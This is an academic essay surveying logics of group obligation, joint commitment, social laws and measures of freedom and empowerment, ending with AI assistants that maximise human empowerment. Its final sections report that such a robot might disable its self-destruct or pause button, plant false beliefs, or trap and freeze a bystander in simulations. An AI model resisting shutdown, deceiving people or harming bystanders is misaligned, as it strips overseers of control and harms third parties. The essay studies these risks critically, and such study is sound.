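Individualist philosophers think that one can restate every claim about a group's obligations as a set of claims about its members' obligations, and collectivists deny this. Tamminga and Hindriks grant the individualist that a group is just a set of people and a group action just a set of individual actions, but they argue that a group's obligations still cannot be reduced to those of its members.

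Their models simplify the values of outcomes by classifying each combination of actions as either ideal or not. If the ideal outcomes at the doorway are those in which exactly one robot passes, the pair is again obliged to bring one about, but neither robot is obliged to go or to wait. A group can therefore have an obligation without any member being obliged to do anything in particular.

The implication also fails in the other direction. Suppose Angela can save the drowning person by swimming, and Bob can save him by using the boat. Angela ought to swim, since that guarantees a rescue whatever Bob does. But as a group they have no obligation to have her swim, because it is equally good if Bob takes the boat and she stays on the shore.

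Tamminga and Hindriks connect the two levels by introducing *member obligations*, drawing on earlier work by Tamminga and Hein Duijf. The members adopt a *group plan*, a set of one or more of the group's best joint actions. A member fulfils its obligation by doing its part in any joint action in the plan.

Some plans fail even if everybody follows them. Suppose the robots plan that one of them goes and the other waits, which includes both best joint actions. If i does its part in the joint action where i goes, and j does its part in the one where j goes, they collide. A plan is *closed* if mixing the parts of its joint actions always produces another joint action in the plan. The plan "i goes and j waits" is closed, as is any plan with a single joint action. If every member follows a closed plan, the group is certain to fulfil its obligation.

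Member obligations can differ from individual obligations. Suppose Angela and Bob can each save the person alone, and they agree that Bob will take the boat while Angela stays on the shore. Staying fulfils her member obligation but not her individual one, since only swimming guarantees a rescue whatever Bob does. The conflict depends on what she may assume about Bob. If he takes the boat as agreed, staying and swimming are equally good. If she doubts he will, she has a strong reason to swim despite the plan.

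An individualist could accept all this and reduce group obligations to member obligations instead. Tamminga and Hindriks give four reasons why this would not work:

- A group can fulfil its obligation although no member follows the plan. If the plan is for i to go and j to wait, and each robot does the opposite, one still passes.
- The members' fulfilling their obligations guarantees that the group fulfils its own only if the plan is closed.
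- To work out their member obligations, people have to start from what the group ought to do.
- Member obligations are not individual obligations, because one can fulfil either without fulfilling the other.

The third reason seems the strongest. An individualist could get around the first two by saying that a group fulfils its obligation exactly when every member does its part in the same best joint action. This correctly restates the group's obligation in terms of individual actions, but the individualist still has to take the group's point of view, comparing what the members can do together, to identify the best joint actions.

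Before anyone adopts a plan, there are no member obligations. Two robots that meet for the first time and collide have failed as a pair, although neither has violated an individual or a member obligation. Tamminga and Hindriks, like Ramírez Abarca, blame only those who have failed to fulfil an obligation, so they would blame neither robot individually. Virginia Held suggested in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do together. On this view, the robots' failure would come earlier, when they could have agreed on a plan, but this does not help if they had no way to communicate.

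*Responsibility gap* is a common term for a case in which a group is responsible but no member is. In his talk *It Takes Two to Tango*, based on joint work with Tamminga and Duijf, van de Putte considers conditions that rule out such gaps. He uses the same kind of game, where everyone receives 1 or everyone receives 0, and concedes that such games are "arguably too simple" for real coordination problems. In these games, for example, a collision in the doorway counts as no worse than both robots waiting.

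### Who has committed to what

A group plan creates obligations for members only if they have adopted it. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that all members have done so and that this is common knowledge. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents which members have committed themselves to what, and with whom.

In their geometric models, a point represents one agent's individual commitment, a line between two points represents a joint commitment of two agents, and a filled triangle represents a joint commitment of three. A filled triangle includes its sides and corners, but three lines can outline a triangle that is not filled in.

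In their main example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party, and Baldo accepts. If Carla declines, the model is a filled triangle in which all three are jointly committed to Alex and Baldo coming and Carla staying away. If she never replies, the model is just a line between Alex and Baldo. Carla does not come in either case, but only in the first has she committed to not coming. If the three instead make separate arrangements in pairs, the model is the outline of a triangle, and the group as a whole has no joint commitment.

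The formula D_G φ means that group G is jointly committed to φ. It is true in a configuration if all of G's members are present and φ holds in every configuration that contains the same points for them. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana describe a model in which agents a and b are jointly committed to both taking part. Neither is committed to this alone, because each agent's point also belongs to a configuration in which the other stays away. This resembles the doorway outcome in which both robots together, but neither alone, see to it that i passes.

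Cignarale and Rincon Galeana's language does not allow this example, because it lets a group be committed only to statements about its own members. They prove that a statement about G's members has the same truth value in every configuration that contains the same points for them. So, for every statement the language allows, G is jointly committed to it exactly when all of G's members are present and the statement is true. The logic can therefore still distinguish silence from refusal, but distinguishing joint commitments from individual ones, as the example does, would require relaxing the restriction.

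The logic also assumes that agents keep their commitments, so if a group is jointly committed to φ, then φ is true. Most logics of obligation reject the corresponding principle, since people often fail to do what they ought. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana defend their assumption by arguing that their operator, like STIT, describes what the agents have arranged to bring about. They leave agents who break their commitments to future work. An extended version of the logic lets agents make, change or withdraw commitments, and removes the configurations that no longer fit.

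These models contain no preferences, so they cannot show whose interests a commitment serves or whether it is a good one. But they can show when an agent has grounds to assume that the condition in a conditional permission holds. For example, suppose robot i may go if robot j waits. If j has committed to waiting, i can rely on that as far as j is reliable. If j has not replied, it might still wait, but i has no commitment to rely on.

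## Choices and rules that leave other agents able to reach their goals

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant called an action right if it "can coexist with everyone's freedom in accordance with a universal law". Unlike a conditional permission, which depends on whose interests an action serves, this principle of right requires each action to leave other people free to act. It also requires a system of rules under which everyone's freedom can coexist. Logicians and computer scientists have formalised versions of both requirements, mostly without mentioning Kant.

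### Leaving room with a single choice

Valentin Goranko and Sebastian Enqvist introduced *socially friendly coalition logic* in 2018. It extends Coalition Logic to agents that pursue their own goals while leaving others able to pursue theirs. Its operator is [C](φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ), where φ is the goal of coalition C and each ψ is a goal of the other agents. As *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* (2023) explains, the formula is true if C has a joint action that meets two conditions:

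- φ is true in every outcome that could follow.
- Each of ψ₁, …, ψₖ is true in at least one outcome that could follow.

A single action has to ensure φ and admit each ψ. The actions of all the agents together determine the outcome, so the agents outside C can then bring about any one of the ψs by acting jointly.

At the doorway, [i](no collision; j passes) is true because i can wait, which ensures that there is no collision and leaves j able to pass. If i goes, the only possible outcomes are a collision and i passing, so j cannot pass. The formula [i](⊤; i passes, j passes) is false because, although either robot may get through, none of i's actions leaves both possibilities open.

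Coalition Logic cannot express this kind of claim. Suppose that in one game i can either lock a gate shut or prop it open, while in another i can also leave it for j to open or shut. Coalition Logic does not distinguish the two games, because in both i can ensure either outcome and j can ensure neither. In the socially friendly logic, [i](⊤; the gate is open, the gate is shut) is true only in the second game. Ciardelli proves that inquisitive action logic can express exactly the same statements as the socially friendly logic, although translating a formula from the former into the latter can make it exponentially longer.

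The 2023 overview illustrates the operator with a family budget. Ann wants a new kitchen, her husband Bill wants a car, and their son Charlie wants a trip to Disneyland. If Ann pays for an expensive kitchen and puts the rest of her savings in the family pool, the others can afford some car or some trip, but not an average car and a trip. If she settles for a cheap kitchen, they can have a car and a trip, or an expensive car, or an expensive trip. A choice that leaves each goal on the list of secondary goals achievable may therefore not leave any two of them achievable together.

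It also matters who can use the remaining options. After Ann buys the expensive kitchen, Bill and Charlie can jointly buy a car, but this does not help Bill if Charlie insists on a trip. The overview mentions a stricter operator that specifies the other coalitions and requires each to have a joint action that guarantees its own goal once C has acted. Ann's choice would meet this requirement for Bill only if he could pay for a car without Charlie's agreement.

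Agents may also need to know what others have chosen. In another example from the overview, Alice is meeting her supervisor in his office, a lecture room or a café, and Bob wants to find her. If somebody tells Bob where the meeting is, he can go there. This is a *reactive* ability, because his action depends on hers. If nobody tells him, he needs one action that works wherever she goes, such as standing at the only entrance to a building that contains all three places. This is a *proactive* ability. Reactive and proactive ability correspond to beta-effectivity and alpha-effectivity respectively, restricted to the actions by which Alice achieves her own goal. The socially friendly operator requires only that a suitable response exist, so Alice could satisfy it even if nobody tells Bob where she is.

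Even with full information about the game, two robots that each leave room for the other will both wait.

### Cooperating without being exposed

An agent that leaves others able to reach their goals may also want protection in case they don't cooperate. Enqvist and Goranko (2020), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, developed a logic for this. A *coalitional goal assignment* gives every coalition a goal, which may be trivial. The corresponding formula is true if there is a single combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which the strategies of each coalition's members guarantee that coalition's goal whatever the agents outside it do. The socially friendly operator with a single secondary goal is a special case, in which C has the goal φ and the coalition of all agents has the goal ψ.

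Suppose the two robots together have the goal that exactly one of them passes, and robot i has the goal of avoiding a collision. They can achieve both goals if i waits and j goes, because waiting protects i whatever j does. If j also has the goal of avoiding a collision, no combination of actions achieves all three goals. Each robot can protect itself only by waiting, and if both wait, neither passes.

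Enqvist and Goranko give an example in which Alice and Bob want to exchange passwords to each other's servers but do not trust each other. Their joint goal is that both eventually have access. Alice also wants Bob never to have access to her data unless she has access to his, and Bob wants the same protection for his data. Whether they can meet all three goals depends on the available actions. If each can only send a password or withhold it, whoever sends one risks getting nothing back. A trusted service that released the passwords only after receiving both would let them meet all three goals.

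The order in which agents move can matter as much as their actions. In a variant of a children's puzzle, three sheep and three wolves have to cross a river in a boat that holds two animals, and wolves eat any sheep they outnumber. A well-known sequence of crossings gets everyone over safely, but only if the wolves cooperate. If a sheep and a wolf are supposed to cross first and the wolf stays behind, two sheep are left with three wolves. Enqvist and Goranko conclude that if all the animals choose at once, the sheep cannot protect themselves while carrying out any joint plan. If the wolves choose first in each round and the sheep can see their choices, the sheep can respond to any deviation in time.

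Protection can also require a record of who did what. In a three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 have one joint goal, and agents 1 and 3 have another. If agent 3 deviates from the plan, agent 1 has to help agent 2, and if agent 2 deviates, agent 1 has to help agent 3. Both deviations lead to the same state, so agent 1 cannot work out whom to help from the sequence of states alone. Enqvist and Goranko therefore let strategies depend on past actions as well as past states, which is unusual in this family of logics.

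They also propose a solution concept, *co-equilibrium*. A combination of strategies is a co-equilibrium if it achieves a common goal when everyone follows it, and if each agent's own strategy guarantees that agent's individual goal even if all the others deviate. They prefer this to Nash equilibrium for games in which agents either succeed or fail. An agent that fails in a Nash equilibrium loses nothing by switching strategies, so it has no reason to keep to its equilibrium strategy.

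However, a co-equilibrium can exist only if every agent could secure its individual goal without help, so none exists at the doorway if each robot's individual goal is to pass. The concept is better suited to agents that already have something to protect, such as their data or safety, than to agents that depend on each other to get what they want.

### What leaving room costs

Robot i keeps the doorway open for robot j by giving up its own chance to pass. How much an agent should have to give up for others is a moral question, but logicians have studied what follows once somebody sets a limit.

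*Ethical Dilemmas of Strategic Coalitions* (Naumov and Yew, 2019) gives an example in which a disease affects three villages. Everyone in a village will die unless it receives medicine, and the company that makes the medicine is willing to donate only enough for two villages. Whatever the company does, it leaves at least one village without medicine, and everyone there will die. Naumov and Yew say that a coalition has a *dilemma* between several statements if each joint action within the limits on sacrifice forces at least one specific statement to be true, though different actions may force different statements. They also require that no shorter list of these statements meets this condition, so "it will rain tomorrow" can't be added to the company's dilemma.

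Limits on sacrifice therefore partly determine which dilemmas exist. If the company were willing to supply three villages, this dilemma would disappear. Other agents' limits matter too. In a second example, all four villages have the same disease, and one company will supply two villages while another will supply one. If the first company chooses villages 1 and 2, neither village 3 nor village 4 is certain to die, because the second company might save either. Neither company has a dilemma alone, but the two together do, because one village must go without. If the second company gave nothing, the first would have a dilemma by itself.

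Dilemmas are closely related to socially friendly choices. If we ignore costs, every joint action of C forces one of φ₁, …, φₙ exactly when [C](⊤; ¬φ₁, …, ¬φₙ) is false, that is, when C has no joint action that leaves every statement avoidable. For example, robot i has a dilemma between "i does not pass" and "j does not pass", because waiting guarantees the first and going guarantees the second. One difference is that Naumov and Yew allow chance to affect the result, so an action may leave an outcome possible that the other agents cannot bring about.

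*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) follows a suggestion by the philosopher Shelly Kagan and treats an agent as less blameworthy the more it would have had to sacrifice to prevent the harm. The paper starts from an incident in Foshan, China, in 2011, when a two-year-old girl was run over and 18 people walked past her before a stranger helped. She later died. Some people declined to blame the passers-by in such cases because courts had held helpers liable for medical bills. In the paper, a coalition is blameable for φ with degree s, where a higher s means less blame, if φ is true and the coalition had a joint action, requiring a sacrifice of at most s, that would have prevented φ whatever the others did.

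The simplified version has three passers-by, and helping costs 1,000 yuan. Either of the first two could have saved the girl, but the third arrived too late. If nobody helps, the first two are each blameable with degree 1,000 and the third is not blameable.

The cost can be the full price of the preventive action or only the extra cost compared with what the agent actually did. Suppose the first passer-by was on his way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child. Helping would have cost him nothing extra, but Cao and Naumov think it wrong to treat his sacrifice as zero, so they use the full price. They accept that the extra cost is a better measure when, for example, a firm could have prevented an accident by spending slightly more on safety. Neither measure seems right in general, since what matters in the wheelchair case is what the money would otherwise have bought.

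This definition of blame concerns whether an agent could have prevented a result, not whether it left room for one. If the robots collide, i is blameable for the collision, because waiting would have prevented it. But i is not blameable for j's failure to pass, even though i was in the way, because no action by i would have ensured that j passed, since j might have waited too. Judging whether i left j enough room would require asking what i would have had to give up to keep j's passing *possible*.

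### Fewer permitted actions, more reachable goals

A rule can give agents abilities that individual consideration cannot. Suppose the doorway game repeats until both robots are through, and a rule allows i to go only in odd-numbered rounds and j only in even-numbered ones. Without the rule, neither robot could ensure that it would ever pass. Although the rule removes half of each robot's opportunities to go, i can now ensure that it passes in the first round and j in the second, provided that both obey.

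Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A *social law* forbids certain actions in certain states. The designer also chooses a set of *focal states*, which agents should be able to reach. The law is *useful* if every agent can get from any focal state to any other by permitted actions, whatever permitted actions the other agents choose. A law can fail this test because it is too strict, as when two robots must always wait, or because it is too lenient, as when both may always go.

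A small traffic system shows the effect more clearly. Four loading bays, numbered clockwise, lie on a circular corridor. Robot i starts in bay 1 and robot j in bay 3. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to stay or move one bay in either direction. They crash if they end up in the same bay or try to swap places.

| Law | Permitted actions per round | Bays i can be sure of visiting without a crash |
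|---|---|---|
| None | stay, clockwise, anticlockwise | 1 |
| No reversing | stay, clockwise | 1 and 2 |
| Always move clockwise | clockwise | all four |

With no law, robot i cannot safely leave bay 1, because robot j might move from bay 3 into bay 2 or bay 4 at the same moment. If reversing is forbidden, i can safely move to bay 2, but j may then stay in bay 3 forever, blocking i. The same reasoning applies to j from its own bay. If both robots must always move clockwise, each visits every bay.

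A social law can increase what an agent can ensure because it restricts what the others may do. Restricting robot i's own actions adds nothing to what i can ensure, so i would do at least as well if the law bound only j. This is one reason to ask whether i will obey it.

A law is useful only relative to the goals its designer chose. A law that requires robots to keep moving prevents a robot from stopping in a bay to unload. The designer could instead have both robots move in even-numbered rounds and stand still in odd-numbered ones, but someone first has to decide that unloading matters. Sen similarly argued that choosing which strategies rights should allow requires a view about results.

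A useful law can also treat agents unequally. If the rule at the doorway always let i go first, both robots would get through, but j would always be second. Kant's principle calls for a universal law, which suggests the same rule for everyone. *First-Order Coalition Logic* (2025) presents a logic with variables for actions, which can express that some action leads to a given result if both agents perform it. The paper argues that the socially friendly logic cannot express every statement of this kind. At the doorway, waiting is the only action that both robots can perform without colliding, so a universal rule that gets anyone through must refer to some difference between them, such as which robot arrived first.

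Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Even on the circular corridor, the two robots can occupy different bays in 12 ways, and in each case a law can permit each robot any of seven non-empty selections from its three actions. This gives 7²⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁰, possible laws.

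In *Social Laws in Alternating Time* (2007), Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge restated the problem in ATL. A social law in their framework has an objective, written as an ATL formula, and a list of the states in which each action is forbidden. The law is effective if the objective is true in the model after the forbidden actions are deleted, which existing programs for checking ATL formulas can test. For the corridor, the objective could include ⟨⟨i⟩⟩(no crash U i is in bay 3), which means that i can ensure that it reaches bay 3 and that there is no crash before then. Deciding whether any effective law exists is still NP-complete, so the more expressive language does not make the general problem harder.

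ATL can also express objectives that go beyond reaching a goal once. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨i⟩⟩F(i is in bay 3) requires that i still be able to reach bay 3 from every state that can arise under the law. This comes closer to protecting a freedom, because it rules out laws that let an agent reach its goal once and then permanently prevent it from doing so again.

### Laws that leave no permitted action

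Social laws of this kind must leave every agent at least one permitted action in every state. Real laws sometimes leave an agent with none, because different authorities write them at different times. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* describes a driver who must stop at stop signs and must not stop in front of military bases, and who comes to a stop sign in front of a base.

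Ava Thomas Wright applies Kant's philosophy of law to autonomous machines. *Rightful Machines* argues that designers should begin with duties of right, which everyone could accept, before turning to duties of virtue, which people dispute in particular cases. Kant denied that duties could conflict. Actual legal duties do conflict, so Wright reads Kant's claim as a demand that lawmakers make the laws an authority enforces consistent.

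Standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting obligations. If one drops only the principle that excludes them, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Some logicians have therefore weakened the remaining principles so that one can still reason when obligations conflict. Wright objects that this leaves the conflict unresolved. Suppose one statute requires punishment for anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has intentionally killed somebody. A court must decide whether punishment is obligatory, so it has to revise one of the statutes, for example by exempting minors from the first, or give one priority over the other.

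Wright therefore proposes a logic that works out each consistent set of conclusions and requires choosing exactly one. In this case, only one of the two sets includes an obligation to punish. A more cautious logic would accept only what both sets contain, which is that a minor has killed someone. The proposed implementation uses *answer set programming*, in which a program lists the consistent sets of conclusions that follow from its rules.

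This formalises only part of Kant's idea. A law that makes both robots wait forever is consistent, but it leaves neither able to pass. Shoham and Tennenholtz's condition of usefulness is closer to the requirement that everyone's freedom coexist, although it does not require equal freedom.

### Whose compliance matters

A useful law guarantees that an agent can reach its goals, but only if the other agents obey the law too. In the corridor, a robot that obeys the law and keeps moving clockwise will still crash if the other robot breaks it by moving anticlockwise into the same bay.

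In *Normative System Games* (2007), by Thomas Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, each agent has a list of goals in order of priority and chooses whether to obey a set of rules. The rules are stable if universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to break them. Deciding whether such a set of rules exists is again NP-complete.

In the single-round doorway game, a rule that i goes and j waits passes this test because it selects an existing equilibrium, so it needs no enforcement. A rule that both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails because each player gains 1 by defecting. A fine of more than 1 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did, which is how Hobbes's "artificial chains" work.

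Agents may break a rule through error or malfunction, even when obeying it is in their interest. In *Robust Normative Systems and a Logic of Norm Compliance* (2010), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge study which agents have to comply for a law to achieve its objective. A group's compliance is *sufficient* if it guarantees the objective whatever the other agents do, and *necessary* if the objective cannot be guaranteed without it.

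The river example shows how much this can depend on a law's details. Suppose three factories discharge into the river, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams a day. Factory A can dump up to 80 grams, and factories B and C up to 50 each. The table compares the totals under two laws, assuming that any factory that breaks the law dumps as much as it can.

| Factories that comply | Limit of 20 each | Limits of 40 for A, 10 for B and 10 for C |
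|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 60 |
| A and B, or A and C | 90 | 100 |
| B and C | 120 (fish die) | 100 |
| A only | 120 (fish die) | 140 (fish die) |
| B only, or C only | 150 (fish die) | 140 (fish die) |

Both laws permit the same total. Under equal limits, A's compliance is necessary for the fish to survive, and compliance by A and either of the other factories is sufficient. Under the unequal limits, compliance by any two factories is sufficient and no single factory's compliance is necessary, so the fish survive any single violation.

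*Power in Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge, 2009) measures each agent's importance with the Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting. The index counts how often an agent's compliance decides whether the objective is achieved, over all combinations of compliance and violation by the others. With equal limits, factory A is decisive in three of four combinations, and B and C in one of four each. With unequal limits, each factory is decisive in two of four. The index is generally very hard to calculate for large systems because the number of combinations doubles with each extra agent, but even a rough estimate can show a designer where one violation would make a law fail.

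The more robust law gives the largest allowance to A, the factory that can do the most damage. It works because A can then add less by breaking its limit, but B and C could fairly complain that they have to cut back because A is dangerous. A designer who cared about equal treatment might prefer to keep the equal limits and inspect A more often.

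## Counting the options an agent leaves to others

Useful social laws and socially friendly choices both protect goals that somebody has listed. An agent that does not know what the others want could instead try to leave them as much freedom as possible, but it would then need a measure of their overall freedom. Braham's measure covers only a person's freedom to do one particular thing.

### Ranking sets of options

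Economists first studied the simplest case, in which one person picks one option from a finite set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for comparing such sets by the freedom of choice they offer:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
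- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms, the one that counts the options. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take two sets that differ in one option, such as {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. The sets {a} and {b} offer the same freedom, and by independence they still do after we add c and then d to both.
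2. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by exchanging one option at a time. All sets of the same size therefore offer the same freedom.
3. The set {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, and by independence this remains true after we add further options to both. Each extra option therefore increases freedom, and a larger set always offers more than a smaller one.

Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle". It takes no account of how similar the options are, so a traveller who can take a train or a red bus counts as no freer than one who can take a red bus or a blue bus. The independence axiom is responsible for this because it disregards how much more a red bus adds to a train than to a blue bus. Counting also gives bad options the same weight as good ones. An employee who must choose between a pay cut and dismissal counts as just as free as one choosing between two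 good jobs.

Amartya Sen argued in 1991 that any plausible ranking has to consider how the person values the options. But a ranking that counts only the person's favourite option goes too far, because the other options then add nothing and people can again become freer by wanting less. Economists have also tried counting only the options that would matter to somebody, or measuring how wide a range the options cover, but someone then has to decide which options matter or which differences are large.

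### Ranking game forms

All these rankings take the set of options as given. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, notes that they therefore ignore negative freedom. The rankings also leave out other people's choices. Bervoets gives the example of someone who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets the neighbours hunt there. The walker can still go into the forest, but may now be shot. Including the hunters in the description of the options would not solve the problem, because it would treat whether the neighbours hunt as the walker's choice.

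Bervoets therefore compares whole game forms from one person's point of view. The comparison uses that person's own preferences over the outcomes but not anyone else's, because a change in the neighbours' tastes should not alter how free their available actions leave the walker. He characterises two criteria:

- *Max* compares the best outcome that the person could reach in each game form.
- *MaxMin* compares the best outcome that the person can guarantee in each game form.

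The table applies them to robot i, with its usual payoffs, after changes to the actions open to robot j.

| Actions open to j | Max for i | MaxMin for i |
|---|---|---|
| Go and Wait | 3 | 1 |
| Wait only | 3 | 3 |
| Go only | 1 | 1 |

Under MaxMin, i becomes freer when j loses the option of going, while under Max, i becomes less free when j loses the option of waiting. These results reflect the main axiom behind each criterion. For Max, the axiom is that giving others more options never reduces a person's freedom, and for MaxMin, that doing so never increases it. Bervoets considers both axioms too extreme. Freedom of speech, for instance, lets other people share ideas with us but also insult us.

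Both criteria satisfy the axiom that an extra option adds no freedom if, on its own, it would be worse than what the person already has. A single outcome therefore determines how free a person is, which is the opposite fault to counting. Suppose the site manager locks the door against i, so that i can only wait. Under Max, this makes i less free if it wants to pass but not if it has no errand on the other side, which is liberation by adaptation again. Under MaxMin, the lock does not reduce i's freedom even if i wants to pass, because i could not have guaranteed passing anyway. Bervoets suggests that later work should add up the values of all the outcomes instead.

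### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that needs no preferences. They defined an agent's *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from its actions to later states:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that somebody who sees S′ learns about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions.

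The agent can be thought of as sending a message to an observer who sees only the resulting state. If eight actions lead to eight different states, the agent can send three bits. If the eight actions lead to only two states, it can send one bit, and if its actions make no difference, it can send nothing. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. It then ranks situations in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does, with the reachable states as the options.

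Uncertainty about other agents can reduce empowerment. Suppose the state records only which robot, if any, is through the door, so that a collision looks the same as both robots waiting. If i knows what j will do, i's empowerment is one bit. If j is equally likely to go or wait, half of the results are "nobody is through", from which an observer can't infer i's action, and i's empowerment falls to half a bit. If the state also records collisions, an observer can always infer i's action from the result, and i has one bit however j behaves. The value therefore depends on how the modeller describes the states, as it does for the outcomes of a game form.

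The doorway example also shows a limitation of measuring empowerment. If i waits, j can choose between passing and leaving both robots where they are. If i goes, j can choose between a collision and letting i through. With the four original outcomes, j has one bit of empowerment in both cases. An assistant in i's position that cared only about j's empowerment in this round would therefore have no reason to wait, even though going leaves j unable to pass. The socially friendly logic distinguishes the two cases, but only after somebody has listed passing as one of j's goals.

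The harm may still reduce j's empowerment later. If a collision left j unable to move, j's empowerment would be zero from then on, so an assistant that considered every future round would have a reason to avoid the collision. Damage counts against an action only to the extent that it reduces j's later options, so an injury that left those options unchanged would not count.

### Counting attainable goals

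*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can favour influence that is useless for every goal a person might have. For example, a heating panel with one button for warmer and one for cooler gives its user one bit of empowerment. A panel that does not control the heating but can turn its own display any of 1,024 colours gives ten bits. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment would install the second panel.

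The alternative they examine comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. It counts the goals that a person could attain instead of the states that the person could reach. Let C(g) be the probability that person h would attain goal g if h were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

Iₕ = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

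where the sum is over all the goals that h might have. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals therefore has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, is worth nothing, because the four goals contribute only a quarter each.

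In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this formula from axioms, some of which resemble those of Pattanaik and Xu. One is that the labels of the goals do not matter, and another is a version of independence. The formula is again a form of counting, but it weights each goal by how reliably the person can attain it.

In the doorway example, j's power depends on which goals are listed. Suppose j's possible goals are to pass and not to pass. Ignoring the discount, j has one bit of power if i waits, because it can attain either goal, and none if i goes, because it can only fail to pass. Empowerment does not capture this distinction. But Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some possible goal, and listing each of the four outcomes as a separate goal also meets this requirement. A collision then counts as a possible goal, and j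 has one bit whether i goes or waits. Because the measure does not use people's actual preferences, it is unaffected when they adapt those preferences to their circumstances, but someone must still decide which goals they might have.

It also depends on a model of how people behave. If people are more likely to choose wrongly from a longer menu, extra options can reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the intended one. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. A robot that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could.

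Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. For goals that exclude one another, they prove that a quantity that rises with a person's power is never greater than goal revelation, which is never greater than empowerment. High power therefore guarantees some goal revelation and some empowerment, but high levels of these don't guarantee power. For example, if somebody secretly swapped the wires of the warmer and cooler buttons, an observer could still use the change in temperature to work out what the user wanted, but the user would always get the opposite. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

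### Assistants with one person to help

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a small simulated grid. A locked door stood between a simulated human and a target cell, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot did not know the target and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In each of five training runs, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and then move out of the human's way. Without the last step, the robot would have blocked the path it had just opened. The test involved only one human, one door and five runs, so it shows only that the method can work.

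They reach less reassuring conclusions about other situations. They expect that a robot able to disable both its pause button and its self-destruct button would usually disable only the self-destruct button. Destroying the robot would permanently deprive the person of its help, so removing that one option preserves many others. If the robot considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. They also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if this would help them attain more goals. Someone who thinks that people have a right to switch off their own machines will object that no number of other options makes up for losing this one. Unlike a sum over goals, Sen's decisive pairs and Nozick's protected choices both single out particular matters in this way.

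*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of empowerment to assistants that suggest code. Such assistants often start well, then continue past the point where the programmer wanted something different. The method cuts off human-written programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest of each program is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and to stop there. The reasoning is that people typing predictable code have little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should type it for them and return control when there is a real decision to make.

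In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, another language model played the programmer, and the method raised the programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over assistants trained by ordinary imitation. These gains are useful, but they are only indirect evidence about freedom, because the method measures how predictable text is, not how many programs the person could still write. The participants may also simply have liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner.

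### Helping one person at another's expense

All these tests involved one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In its simulated grids, a user and a bystander each try to reach a goal while an assistant moves boxes around. The two do not compete, since their rewards are independent and they can occupy the same goal square. The assistant knows neither goal and is rewarded in training only for increasing the user's options. The paper tests four measures of those options: an estimate of empowerment, the number of squares the user could reach, and two measures of how varied the user's final positions would be.

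In all four example grids, and with all four measures, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment. In one grid, it freed the user from a corner by pushing a box into a hallway, where the box trapped the bystander. Yang and colleagues note that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by moving aside. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on.

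The researchers then generated 110 versions of the hallway grid with different positions for the goals and for the keys that the two had to collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. We can't infer from this how often the problem would arise in a home or a hospital, because the researchers designed the grid to have a narrow passage and to start with the user trapped. They also varied only the goals and keys, and an assistant whose reward ignores goals has little reason to act differently when the goals move. The experiment does show that an assistant can harm a bystander even when the bystander's goals don't conflict with the user's.

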